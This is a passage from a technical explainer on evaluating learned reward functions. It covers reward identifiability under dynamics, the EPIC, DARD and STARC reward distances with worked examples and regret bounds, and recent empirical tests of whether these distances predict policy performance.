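One remedy is to allow fewer possible rewards. If no difference between two allowed rewards could come from shaping or from the constraints, the demonstrations identify the reward exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, where two cells carried a reward of 0.5 and constraints limited the time spent in two regions. An algorithm that did not account for the constraints and could assign a reward to any cell produced a policy that scored only 0.01 below the expert in training. With the constraints lifted, the policy scored 0.59 below the expert. In the same test, the gap was 0.0017 for an algorithm that accounted for the constraints, and practically zero when that algorithm could place rewards only at the edge of the grid. That restriction worked because the true reward satisfied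 it, and a designer would have to know this in advance.

### Choosing the training dynamics

Another remedy is to watch the expert under more than one set of dynamics. If the expert goes straight to the customer when the charger door is locked, that rules out the reward of 7 for driving at the door. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same two researchers, showed that a reward learned under two sets of dynamics transfers better the more the two differ. The paper measures the difference with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. Each set of dynamics hides certain changes to the reward, and these changes form something like a plane. Only changes that lie in both planes stay hidden. Adding a constant to the reward is always such a change, so the smallest angle is always zero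 and the transfer guarantee depends on the second smallest.

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to know which dynamics to collect them under. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the dynamics as it learns. It first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the dynamics expected to add the most information, which are those where the expert's behavior would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

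They proved that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the dynamics can reveal, and adding redundant dynamics doesn't slow it. Dynamics outside the training set incur a further loss from any features that none of the training dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations from the same set can't reduce it.

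Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten sets of dynamics to choose from. When all ten revealed the same information, the choice made no difference, and imitating the expert worked about as well as learning a reward. When the ten differed, methods that used only one set stopped improving too early, and this got worse as the differences grew. When all ten were about equally different, the active method chose them almost in rotation. The active method helped most when some sets were redundant and others unusual.

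The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations from the uneven training set, the worst loss was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.196 for simple rotation and 0.244 for a reward learned under one set of dynamics. Directly copying the expert's actions under one set of dynamics gave 0.200. A reward learned in too few conditions transferred worse than plain imitation, even though people usually learn rewards because they expect them to transfer better.

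In a second test, the method chose from 100 small mazes with rewards at three goals. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary cells were worth the same. So a situation where the system can't do its task may still be a good test of its reward.

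All of these experiments used small environments and simulated experts that fit the algorithm's assumptions. The theory allows for an imperfect expert, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. It is still an open question whether the method works with human demonstrators and rewards learned by neural networks.

### From behavior to content

As the range of environments grows, fewer errors in a reward can stay hidden. In one environment, a reward that encourages skidding can be equivalent to one that penalizes it. The two are no longer equivalent if they must order all policies the same way under every set of dynamics. Scaling or shaping a reward always preserves this stricter equivalence, and someone comparing the content of two rewards would want to ignore those changes anyway. Equivalence across all environments is therefore close to a definition of content.

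For reward functions, the two criteria differ mainly in the range of situations they cover. A behavioral judgment applies to the environments the evaluator has chosen, while a judgment of content is meant to apply to all environments. The appropriate range depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer who only wants to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's true reward, while someone who wants to know the expert's preferences does. A robot that will always work in the same warehouse is closer to the first case, and a system that its owners will move to new places is closer to the second.

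Rewards that lead to the same behavior in every environment can still differ in content. The heater's two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment, but they rank a gamble differently. Rules that exist only in a network's weights may also differ in algorithm. Nobody can run a system in every possible environment, so an evaluator who wants assurance across that range has to examine the reward itself or choose test conditions that would expose the errors the training data couldn't rule out.

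## EPIC: measuring how far a learned reward is from the intended one

Gleave and colleagues devised the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two reward functions are, apart from differences in shaping and scale. They believed it was the first method to do this without training a policy.

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that shaping does not change, then measures how closely the two standard forms correlate. The result depends on the coverage distribution, the evaluator's choice of which transitions to compare and how much weight to give each.

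### Removing the shaping

The standard form is called the *canonical reward*. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, A is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ to the original reward and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The last term is the same for every transition, so it only shifts all the rewards by a constant.

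To see why shaping cancels, take a reward that consists of nothing but shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential. The average reward for leaving s′ is then γm − Φ(s′), the average for leaving s is γm − Φ(s), and the average over all moves is γm − m. The canonical reward is

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γm − Φ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − γ[γm − m] = 0.

The canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms, and the canonical form of shaping is zero, so adding shaping to a reward doesn't change its canonical form.

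The delivery robot's potentials were 2 at the depot, 10 at the charger and 0 at the customer, which average 4 if the three places have equal weight. With γ = 0.9, shaping added 7 to the move from depot to charger. The formula adds 0.9 × (3.6 − 10) = −5.76, subtracts 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, and subtracts 0.9 × (3.6 − 4) = −0.36. The total is 7 − 5.76 − 1.6 + 0.36 = 0.

These averages include moves the robot can't make, such as jumping from the customer to the depot. Gleave and colleagues left the transition dynamics out of the formula because a move that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the formula evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the reward's values may be inaccurate.

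Converting a reward to canonical form means shaping it, with the average reward for leaving each state as that state's potential, and then shifting it by a constant. The canonical reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the original. Gleave and colleagues also describe it as the version of the reward in which leaving any state earns zero on average.

### Measuring what remains

Two canonical rewards may still differ in scale. EPIC deals with this by using the Pearson correlation ρ, which stays the same when someone multiplies either reward by a positive number or adds a constant to it. The distance is

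D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1, as between a reward and its negative, gives a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 is much closer to "unrelated" than it may sound. The distance also equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards after each is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

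If the coverage includes every transition, the distance is zero only when the two rewards differ only by shaping and a positive factor. The heater's two rewards, which always have the same optimal policies but differ on a coin flip, have a distance of 0.28 if the three settings have equal weight. This is reasonable by the content criterion, but an evaluator who cares only about perfectly optimized policies would call it a false alarm.

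### The A, B, C case

In the earlier example of three states, suppose the intended reward is 2 for reaching A, 1 for B and 0 for C, while the learned reward is 2, 0 and 1. Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so the average reward for leaving a state is the same for every state. The canonical reward is then the original reward minus its average, and EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the two sets of values.

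With equal weights, both rewards average 1. The intended values differ from this average by 1, 0 and −1, and the learned values by 1, −1 and 0. The products of the paired differences average 1/3, which is the covariance. Both variances are 2/3, so the correlation is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and the distance is √0.5/√2 = 0.5.

The result changes if the evaluator leaves out one of the states:

| States covered, with equal weight | Correlation | EPIC distance |
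|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward ranks B and C in the wrong order, so leaving either one out of the comparison hides the mistake. Leaving out A makes the distance as large as possible, because the two rewards rank the remaining states in opposite orders. The EPIC distance therefore depends on which transitions the evaluator considers relevant, as well as on the two reward functions.

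Including C but giving it little weight hides most of the error. If C has a weight of 1% and A and B share the rest equally, the distance is only about 0.15. Taking the coverage from the agent's own record would be the worst choice, because the agent always goes to A, so neither reward varies and there is no correlation to calculate.

An evaluator using EPIC only has to include B and C to catch the mistake. This is easier than thinking to remove A from a behavioral test, but an evaluator can still fail to include them.

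The distance also doesn't show when a mistake will matter. If the learned reward were 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, the distance would again be 0.5. But this agent would go to B on its first day, so any behavioral test would catch the mistake.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let R be the intended reward, π a policy that is optimal for it, and π̂ a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. If G(π) is the return of a policy under R, and there are finitely many states and actions, then

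G(π) − G(π̂) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

The constant K measures how well the coverage matches what the two policies do. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage weight must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at that step. If a policy makes some transition half the time and the coverage gives it a weight of 0.01, K is at least 50. The norm ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square of the intended reward under the coverage distribution. The proofs in the paper's appendix use the average of the squares, not their sum, so the norm doesn't grow with the number of states.

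The factor of 16 comes from three steps in the proof:

- The distance is half a root-mean-square difference, so the average absolute difference between the rescaled rewards is at most 2D.
- Regret involves the gap between the two rewards twice, which doubles the bound. Moving from the coverage distribution to the policies' own transitions multiplies it by K, and adding up the discounted steps divides it by 1 − γ.
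- Undoing the rescaling can multiply the result by 4, because the canonical reward's root-mean-square can be up to four times that of the original reward.

Each step allows for the worst case, and the A, B, C example shows how loose the bound can be. With equal weights, ‖R‖₂ is √((4 + 1 + 0)/3), or about 1.29. A policy that always goes to A puts all its weight on a state with a third of the coverage, so K is at least 3. K would be larger if the evaluator counted transitions with different starting states or actions separately. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is at least 16 × 3 × 1.29 × 0.5 / 0.1, or about 310.

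No policy in this example can have a regret above 20, because the return is at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and never less than 0. The actual regret is 0 while A is within reach. If A is gone, the agent collects 0 at each step instead of 1, so the regret is 10. The bound falls below 20 only if the distance is less than about 0.032, which requires a correlation above about 0.998.

If the coverage leaves out C, the distance and the bound are both 0. The bound is correct as long as A is within reach, because neither policy visits C. Once A is gone, the policy trained on the learned reward goes to C. The coverage gives C no weight, so no value of K is large enough and the theorem no longer applies.

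To use the bound, an evaluator therefore needs some idea of where both policies will go, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that working this out is often intractable. Uniform coverage avoids the problem by guaranteeing that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, but for a grid of 100 cells and four actions, that maximum is 40,000. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment where the coverage includes what the policies do. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no metric built like EPIC meets STARC's standard of soundness.

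When states are continuous, as in robotics, even K isn't enough. A policy may follow a path so thin that it has zero probability under the coverage distribution, and the reward along that path could be anything without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward can't change too sharply between neighboring transitions.

A large distance doesn't guarantee a large regret. Suppose the environment moves the agent to a random state no matter what action the agent takes. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero for any learned reward. No reward distance can avoid this, because it results from the environment, not the rewards.

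### Tests on hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards they had written themselves, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. They used a grid of nine cells and gave equal weight to every combination of cell and action. The EPIC distance between the equivalent Sparse and Dense rewards was 0.

The distance between Path and Cliff, the two rewards that favor the same route on a firm floor but not on a slippery one, was 0.27. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge and 1 for the safer row. The calculation covered steps over the edge, which a good policy on a firm floor would never take, but it didn't involve a slippery floor.

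They also compared EPIC with a simpler measure, based on the correlation between the total returns that two rewards give to the same runs. In a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the center, EPIC put the equivalent pairs less than 0.001 apart, while the simpler measure put one of them 0.56 apart. Shaping shifts a run's return by the potential of its starting state, which varied from run to run in this task, so the shift didn't cancel.

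EPIC was also faster than training policies. For 25 comparisons in this task, a quick version took 17 seconds and a more precise one just under two hours, while training policies took over four hours. The quick version looked up reward values about 17 million times, and the precise one about a billion times. This is practical when both rewards are computer programs, but a person couldn't answer that many questions about the intended reward. Researchers still use EPIC to compare programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for example, uses it to study how language models revise the reward code they write.

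### Learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data based on the true reward. They learned one by regression on the true reward values and another from preferences between short runs. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a policy imitates an expert while a second network learns to tell the policy from the expert and supplies the reward. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other depended on the state and action.

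They measured each reward's distance from the true one with coverage from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. A policy trained in the original maze would run into the new wall. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
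|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers wrote the Mirage reward to produce a misleading distance. For the four learned rewards, the distances predicted success well. The two close rewards produced good policies in both mazes, and the two distant ones produced bad policies in both, even though all the distances were measured in the original maze. Each distance changed by less than a factor of two between types of coverage, and the order of the four rewards stayed the same.

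This is good evidence that EPIC can separate a usable reward from a useless one, but weaker evidence that it can rank two usable ones. The regression reward was closer to the true reward than the preference reward was, yet policies trained on it did worse in the altered maze. Policies trained on the preference reward also did better there than policies trained on the true reward, probably because the rewards differed in how easily the algorithm could optimize them. Gleave and colleagues also tracked the distance and the regret during reward training and found that the two were highly correlated. This adds many more data points, though all from the same task.

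The comparison also favored regression and preferences, because those methods trained on fresh samples from the coverage distribution, the same kind of transitions EPIC uses to evaluate rewards. The AIRL rewards were learned from an expert's demonstrations, which contain little information about what happens away from the expert's route.

### Good policies with bad rewards

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze. The policy for the state-only reward returned −5.43, and the one for the state-and-action reward returned −5.05, slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. An evaluator who watched these policies would have approved both rewards. But the rewards had EPIC distances between 0.40 and 0.93 from the true reward, and new policies trained on them failed.

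Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator is judging. McKinney and colleagues point out that someone who needs a policy only for the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. But they argue that such a method hasn't really learned a reward function, and has at most learned a policy with the reward as a training aid.

AIRL doesn't always fail this way. In the paper that introduced it, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the state-only reward led a policy to the goal after the maze changed. AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, and Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five, so the difference may be due to the implementation or to chance.

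*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards with feedback and then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. So a reward can pass a test with one new policy and still fail when a policy is optimized more heavily for it.

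### The Mirage reward

The Mirage reward is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the opposite side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert policy has no reason to go there.

With random coverage, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any learned reward, and with expert coverage it was 0.00005 away. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Only the mixed coverage showed a large distance, 0.397. The expert part of the mixture took the agent around the wall, and the random part then made it stray from the route to the goal, so some runs came near the mirage.

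The regret bound still holds in cases like this, but K is so large that the bound is not useful, because a policy trained on such a reward spends its time in a place to which the coverage gives almost no weight. An evaluator could not have detected the problem from the small distance alone, but the uncertainty of the estimate might have been a clue. With random coverage, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.003 to 0.035. This was much wider, relative to the distance, than the interval for any learned reward, presumably because the estimate depended on a few visits near the mirage.

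Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, and none of them exposed Mirage. One confined a random policy to a tiny square that didn't include the goal, which gave Mirage a distance of 0.00003. It also made the regression reward look worse than one of the AIRL rewards, with distances of 0.705 and 0.558. Another drew states at random without regard to physics, so most of the moves it covered were impossible.

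For safety rules, Mirage is a more worrying case than the AIRL rewards. Safety rules often concern states that a competent agent avoids and a clumsy one seldom reaches. A learned reward could be right about ordinary driving and wrong about a rare kind of crash, and most ways of collecting data would give the crash almost no weight. An evaluator can add those transitions to the coverage by hand, without training a policy that crashes, but has to suspect the error first.

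### Gaps in the data

A complete EPIC calculation requires the reward for every combination of starting state, action and next state, including impossible ones. An evaluator may have only a record of the rewards for observed moves, which can leave most of these values missing. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses the example of a grid of 100 cells. If an action could link any two cells, there would be at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

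To show the effect, they used a reward of 1 for every move in a world with eight states, and added random shaping. The canonical reward should be 0 however large the shaping is. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for one transition. When the sample included every transition, the result was always 0. When about a third of the transitions were missing, the results still averaged about 0 but had a standard deviation of 2.84. With about 77% missing, the standard deviation rose to 7.36.

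This happens because the usual approximation of the averages adds up the rewards in the sample but divides by the number of transitions that a complete sample would contain. The shaping then no longer cancels, and the remainder can make two equivalent rewards look different. Gaps in coverage can therefore hide a real disagreement, as when C is missing, or create a false one.

As a rule of thumb, Gleave and colleagues say that narrow coverage overestimates how similar two rewards are and broad coverage underestimates it. In a safety evaluation, underestimating similarity is usually less dangerous, because it leads to unnecessary checks rather than misplaced trust. But when coverage is too broad, most of the weight falls on transitions that could never happen, and a mistake in a few important transitions barely affects the result. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions,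 which requires judging which environments the system may encounter.

### Comparing without the intended reward

EPIC also requires the intended reward in a form that a computer can evaluate. Researchers have this in a benchmark because they wrote the intended reward themselves. A developer who could write out the intended reward for a real task would have little reason to learn a reward.

Gleave and colleagues propose using a substitute for the intended reward. A benchmark's creators can collect a large amount of human data once, train a careful reward model on it, and compare later models with that one. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the intended reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the intended one. Establishing the 0.05 is difficult because it again requires some knowledge of the intended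 reward.

Another proposal is to compare learned rewards with each other. If models trained with different methods or data form clusters, Gleave and colleagues expect the larger clusters to be more likely correct, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. An evaluator could then examine one member closely and extend some of the conclusions to the others. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share training data. If none of the data include a choice between B and C, several models could rank them in the same wrong order.

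## Later reward distances and whether they predict performance

Unlike EPIC, two later reward distances, DARD and STARC, use information about how the environment works. Researchers have tested whether a smaller distance predicts a better policy, with mixed results.

### DARD

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, which a learned reward may score unreliably. For example, recordings of a robot moving around a house never show it jumping from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step, so a network trained on them could give that jump any score.

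In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Blake Wulfe and colleagues replaced these jumps with moves drawn from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) transforms a reward as follows:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

This looks almost the same as EPIC's formula, but S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. If the reward is nothing but shaping, the four terms are

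[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′)] − [γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)] − [γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′)] = 0.

The last term pairs a neighbor of s with a neighbor of s′, so it can include moves that aren't quite possible, but these are much closer to real moves than a jump across the house. The final step computes the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls to reach a goal, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one and trained policies on each. The Feasibility reward, which they wrote by hand, matches a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. The regression reward is a network trained on the shaped reward's values, and the preference reward is a network trained on synthetic comparisons.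 These are the results with coverage from a random policy:

| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

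In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward produced excellent policies, even though its EPIC distance from the true reward was about as large as an unrelated reward's would be. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on random jumps like those in EPIC's averages, the distance fell to 0.014, which confirms that it had been large because the original network wasn't trained on such jumps. In Reacher, the preference reward had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the regression reward did, but its policies earned less than half as much. DARD ranked these two rewards correctly in both tasks, including with expert coverage.

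The order of the DARD distances was more informative than their size. In Reacher, a difference of only 0.014 separated a reward that worked from one that mostly failed. In Bouncing Balls, the distance between the true and shaped rewards was 0, but policies trained on the shaped reward did better because it was easier to optimize. The evidence is also narrow because each task had only two ordinary learned rewards. The researchers deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls network an input that would make its scores unreliable on impossible moves, so EPIC's result there shows how badly it can fail but not how often.

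DARD's main drawback is that it assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same. It gives the Feasibility reward a distance of 0, but if the environment changed so that some of the impossible moves became possible, an agent trained on this reward would pursue random rewards. EPIC's large distance would have correctly predicted that failure.

DARD also needs a model of the environment. A learned model usually gave nearly the same distances as the original one. But in Reacher with expert coverage, small errors in the predicted states lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, making it look closer to the true reward than it was. DARD also works poorly when the reward barely changes from one moment to the next, because it then mostly measures noise in the network. This happened in PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments. The DARD paper doesn't prove a regret bound.

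### STARC

*STARC*, which Gleave co-wrote, introduced a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. An evaluator calculates one in three steps:

1. *Canonicalize*: convert each reward to a standard form that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping.
2. *Normalize*: divide each standard form by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
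3. *Measure*: calculate the distance between the two results, for example the ordinary straight-line distance.

One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and work out the expected return V(s) from each state under the reward in question. The standard form is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is drawn from the states that action a can lead to. This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once, and then following the fixed policy, compared with following the fixed policy all along.

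In the skidding car example, hard braking on the ordinary road averages 0 under both the intended and the learned reward, and gentle braking earns −2. If the fixed policy chooses between them by a coin flip, V is −1. The standard form is then 1 for hard braking and −1 for gentle braking under both rewards, so the distance is 0. On the icy road, hard braking averages −4 under the intended reward and 4 under the learned one, so V is −3 under the intended reward and 1 under the learned one. The standard form for hard and gentle braking is −1 and 1 under the intended reward, and 3 and −3 under the learned reward. After normalization these are exact opposites, so the distance is at its maximum. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it gives the same positive distance on both roads if the coverage is the same.

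A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in the environment under study.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Let J₁ be a policy's return under the intended reward and J₂ its return under the learned one. Let M be the difference between the best and worst possible values of J₁. Now suppose a developer switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). *STARC* proves two bounds for a distance d:

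- *Upper bound*: for every such switch, the regret is at most U × M × d.
- *Lower bound*: for at least one such switch, the regret is at least L × M × d.

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The upper bound covers switches between any two policies, including half-trained ones, while the original EPIC bound covered only optimal policies.

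Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Let W be the worst regret divided by M. If d₁ has the lower constant L₁ and d₂ has the upper constant U₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. This is a weak form of uniqueness, because two distances that agree only to within a factor of 10 can still rank two learned rewards differently by how close they are to the intended one.

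EPIC has neither bound. The upper bound fails because EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the reward function, while STARC's depends on M, the amount of reward that the choice of policy can affect. Suppose the intended and learned rewards both give hard braking 1,000 for a stop and −9,000 for a skid, which averages 0 on the ordinary road. The intended reward gives gentle braking −2, and the learned one gives it 2. The learned reward therefore ranks the two actions backward, and an agent trained on it loses all the reward that its choice could affect. But the large values they share make the two rewards almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. The 2020 bound still holds because it multiplies this tiny distance by the size of the reward.

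The lower bound fails because EPIC can separate rewards that rank all policies the same way. Suppose only pulling a lever earns reward, and each pull turns on either a red or a green light by chance. One reward function gives 1 for red and 0.1 for green, and another gives 0.1 for red and 1 for green. Whatever the odds and the rest of the dynamics, only pulling the lever has positive expected reward under either function, so both rank policies by how often and how early they pull it. But no combination of shaping and positive scaling turns one reward into the other, so the EPIC distance between them is positive. The counterexample in *STARC* has the same structure.

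This is a flaw if the distance is meant to track regret. By the content criterion it looks more like a correct result, because the two rewards disagree about which light is better, even though the agent never gets to choose between the lights.

### Can any distance bound regret from below?

STARC's lower bound is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' point that a large distance can't guarantee a large regret in every environment, because they were discussing distances that stay the same when the dynamics change, whereas an evaluator recalculates a STARC distance for each environment. For example, if the agent lands in a random state whatever it does, and the reward depends only on that state, every action is equally good. The standard form of every such reward is then zero, so the STARC distance between any two of them is also zero.

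The lower bound also applies to the worst switch between policies, which training may not make. In the A, B, C example, with a discount factor of 0.9, always going to B returns 10 under the intended reward and always going to C returns 0. The learned reward ranks C above B, so it favors switching from B to C, which loses half of the possible range of 20. A fully trained agent still goes to A and loses nothing. A positive STARC distance therefore shows that some change favored by the learned reward would be harmful, even if the finished policy is perfect.

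These distances have a tighter link to regret, but in exchange each applies to only one environment. *STARC* doesn't treat this as a serious limitation, since an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the system will operate. That works if the evaluator knows those dynamics. In the car example, a distance of 0 calculated for a dry road may not hold on ice.

STARC predicted regret better than EPIC and DARD in the paper's own tests. The researchers generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments and compared each distance with the regret of fully optimized policies. With the same method of normalizing and measuring, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. A different method raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. But random rewards range from very similar to completely opposed, so they're easier to tell apart than several decent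 attempts at the same task.

In larger environments, an evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. In a test in Reacher, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but an evaluator could not have told from the 0.90 that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

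### Low error on training data

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on data like those it was trained on. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error on such data doesn't guarantee low regret once a policy optimizes the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's training data include one run in 1,000 that crosses the playground. The intended return for that route is −50, but the learned reward gives it 10. The learned reward is correct for every other route, including the best one, which returns 4.5. Its average error is therefore 60/1,000 = 0.06, but a robot trained on this reward will cross the playground every time, for a regret of 54.5. If one run in 10,000 crossed the playground, the average error would be ten times smaller and the regret would be the same. Optimization favors the routes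 with the highest learned reward, so an error on a route that was rare in the data can determine what the robot does on every run.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if the training data cover every possibility. In the example with 1,000 runs, an average error below about 0.054 would rule out ranking the playground above the best route. But how low the error must be depends on how rare the worst mistakes are in the data. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions where a reward meets that level and still leads to high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, as they do in RLHF.

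*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds how much this shift can magnify an error. The gap between a policy's learned and true reward is at most the root-mean-square error on the training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those data. For a robot that always crosses the playground, the factor is √1,000, or about 32. The root-mean-square error is about 1.9, so the bound is 60, exactly how much the learned reward overrates this policy. The bound doesn't apply if the policy does something absent from the training data.

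The usual penalty allows such errors because the policy depends on the exponential of the learned reward (*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, 2026). With a penalty of strength 1, overrating an output by 5 makes it about 150 times as likely relative to the other outputs. A small average error can therefore have a large effect on the policy if the mistakes are near the top of the reward scale.

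### Tests from 2026

Two studies from 2026 compared EPIC distances with the performance of trained policies. In the October study, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote reward code, the researchers trained policies on it, and the model revised the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the *reference reward*, the hand-designed reward that came with the benchmark, which the language model never saw. They ran four methods for five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks and four simpler control tasks.

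The policies improved, but the rewards generally didn't move closer to the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by up to 0.06. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On the control tasks, two methods moved away from the reference, one stayed about the same and one moved closer by 0.10. Closeness to the reference also didn't predict success overall. A strongly negative correlation between distance and score would show that it did, but the correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the control tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

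The August study, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that distance and performance improved together. Its reward was a vision-language model that scores a camera image by how well the image matches a written goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". These scores can be noisy, so the researchers tuned the model so that its scores would reflect simple facts about each task. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should score the same as one leaning 15 degrees to the right.

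| Task | EPIC distance before tuning | EPIC distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.296 | 0.261 |

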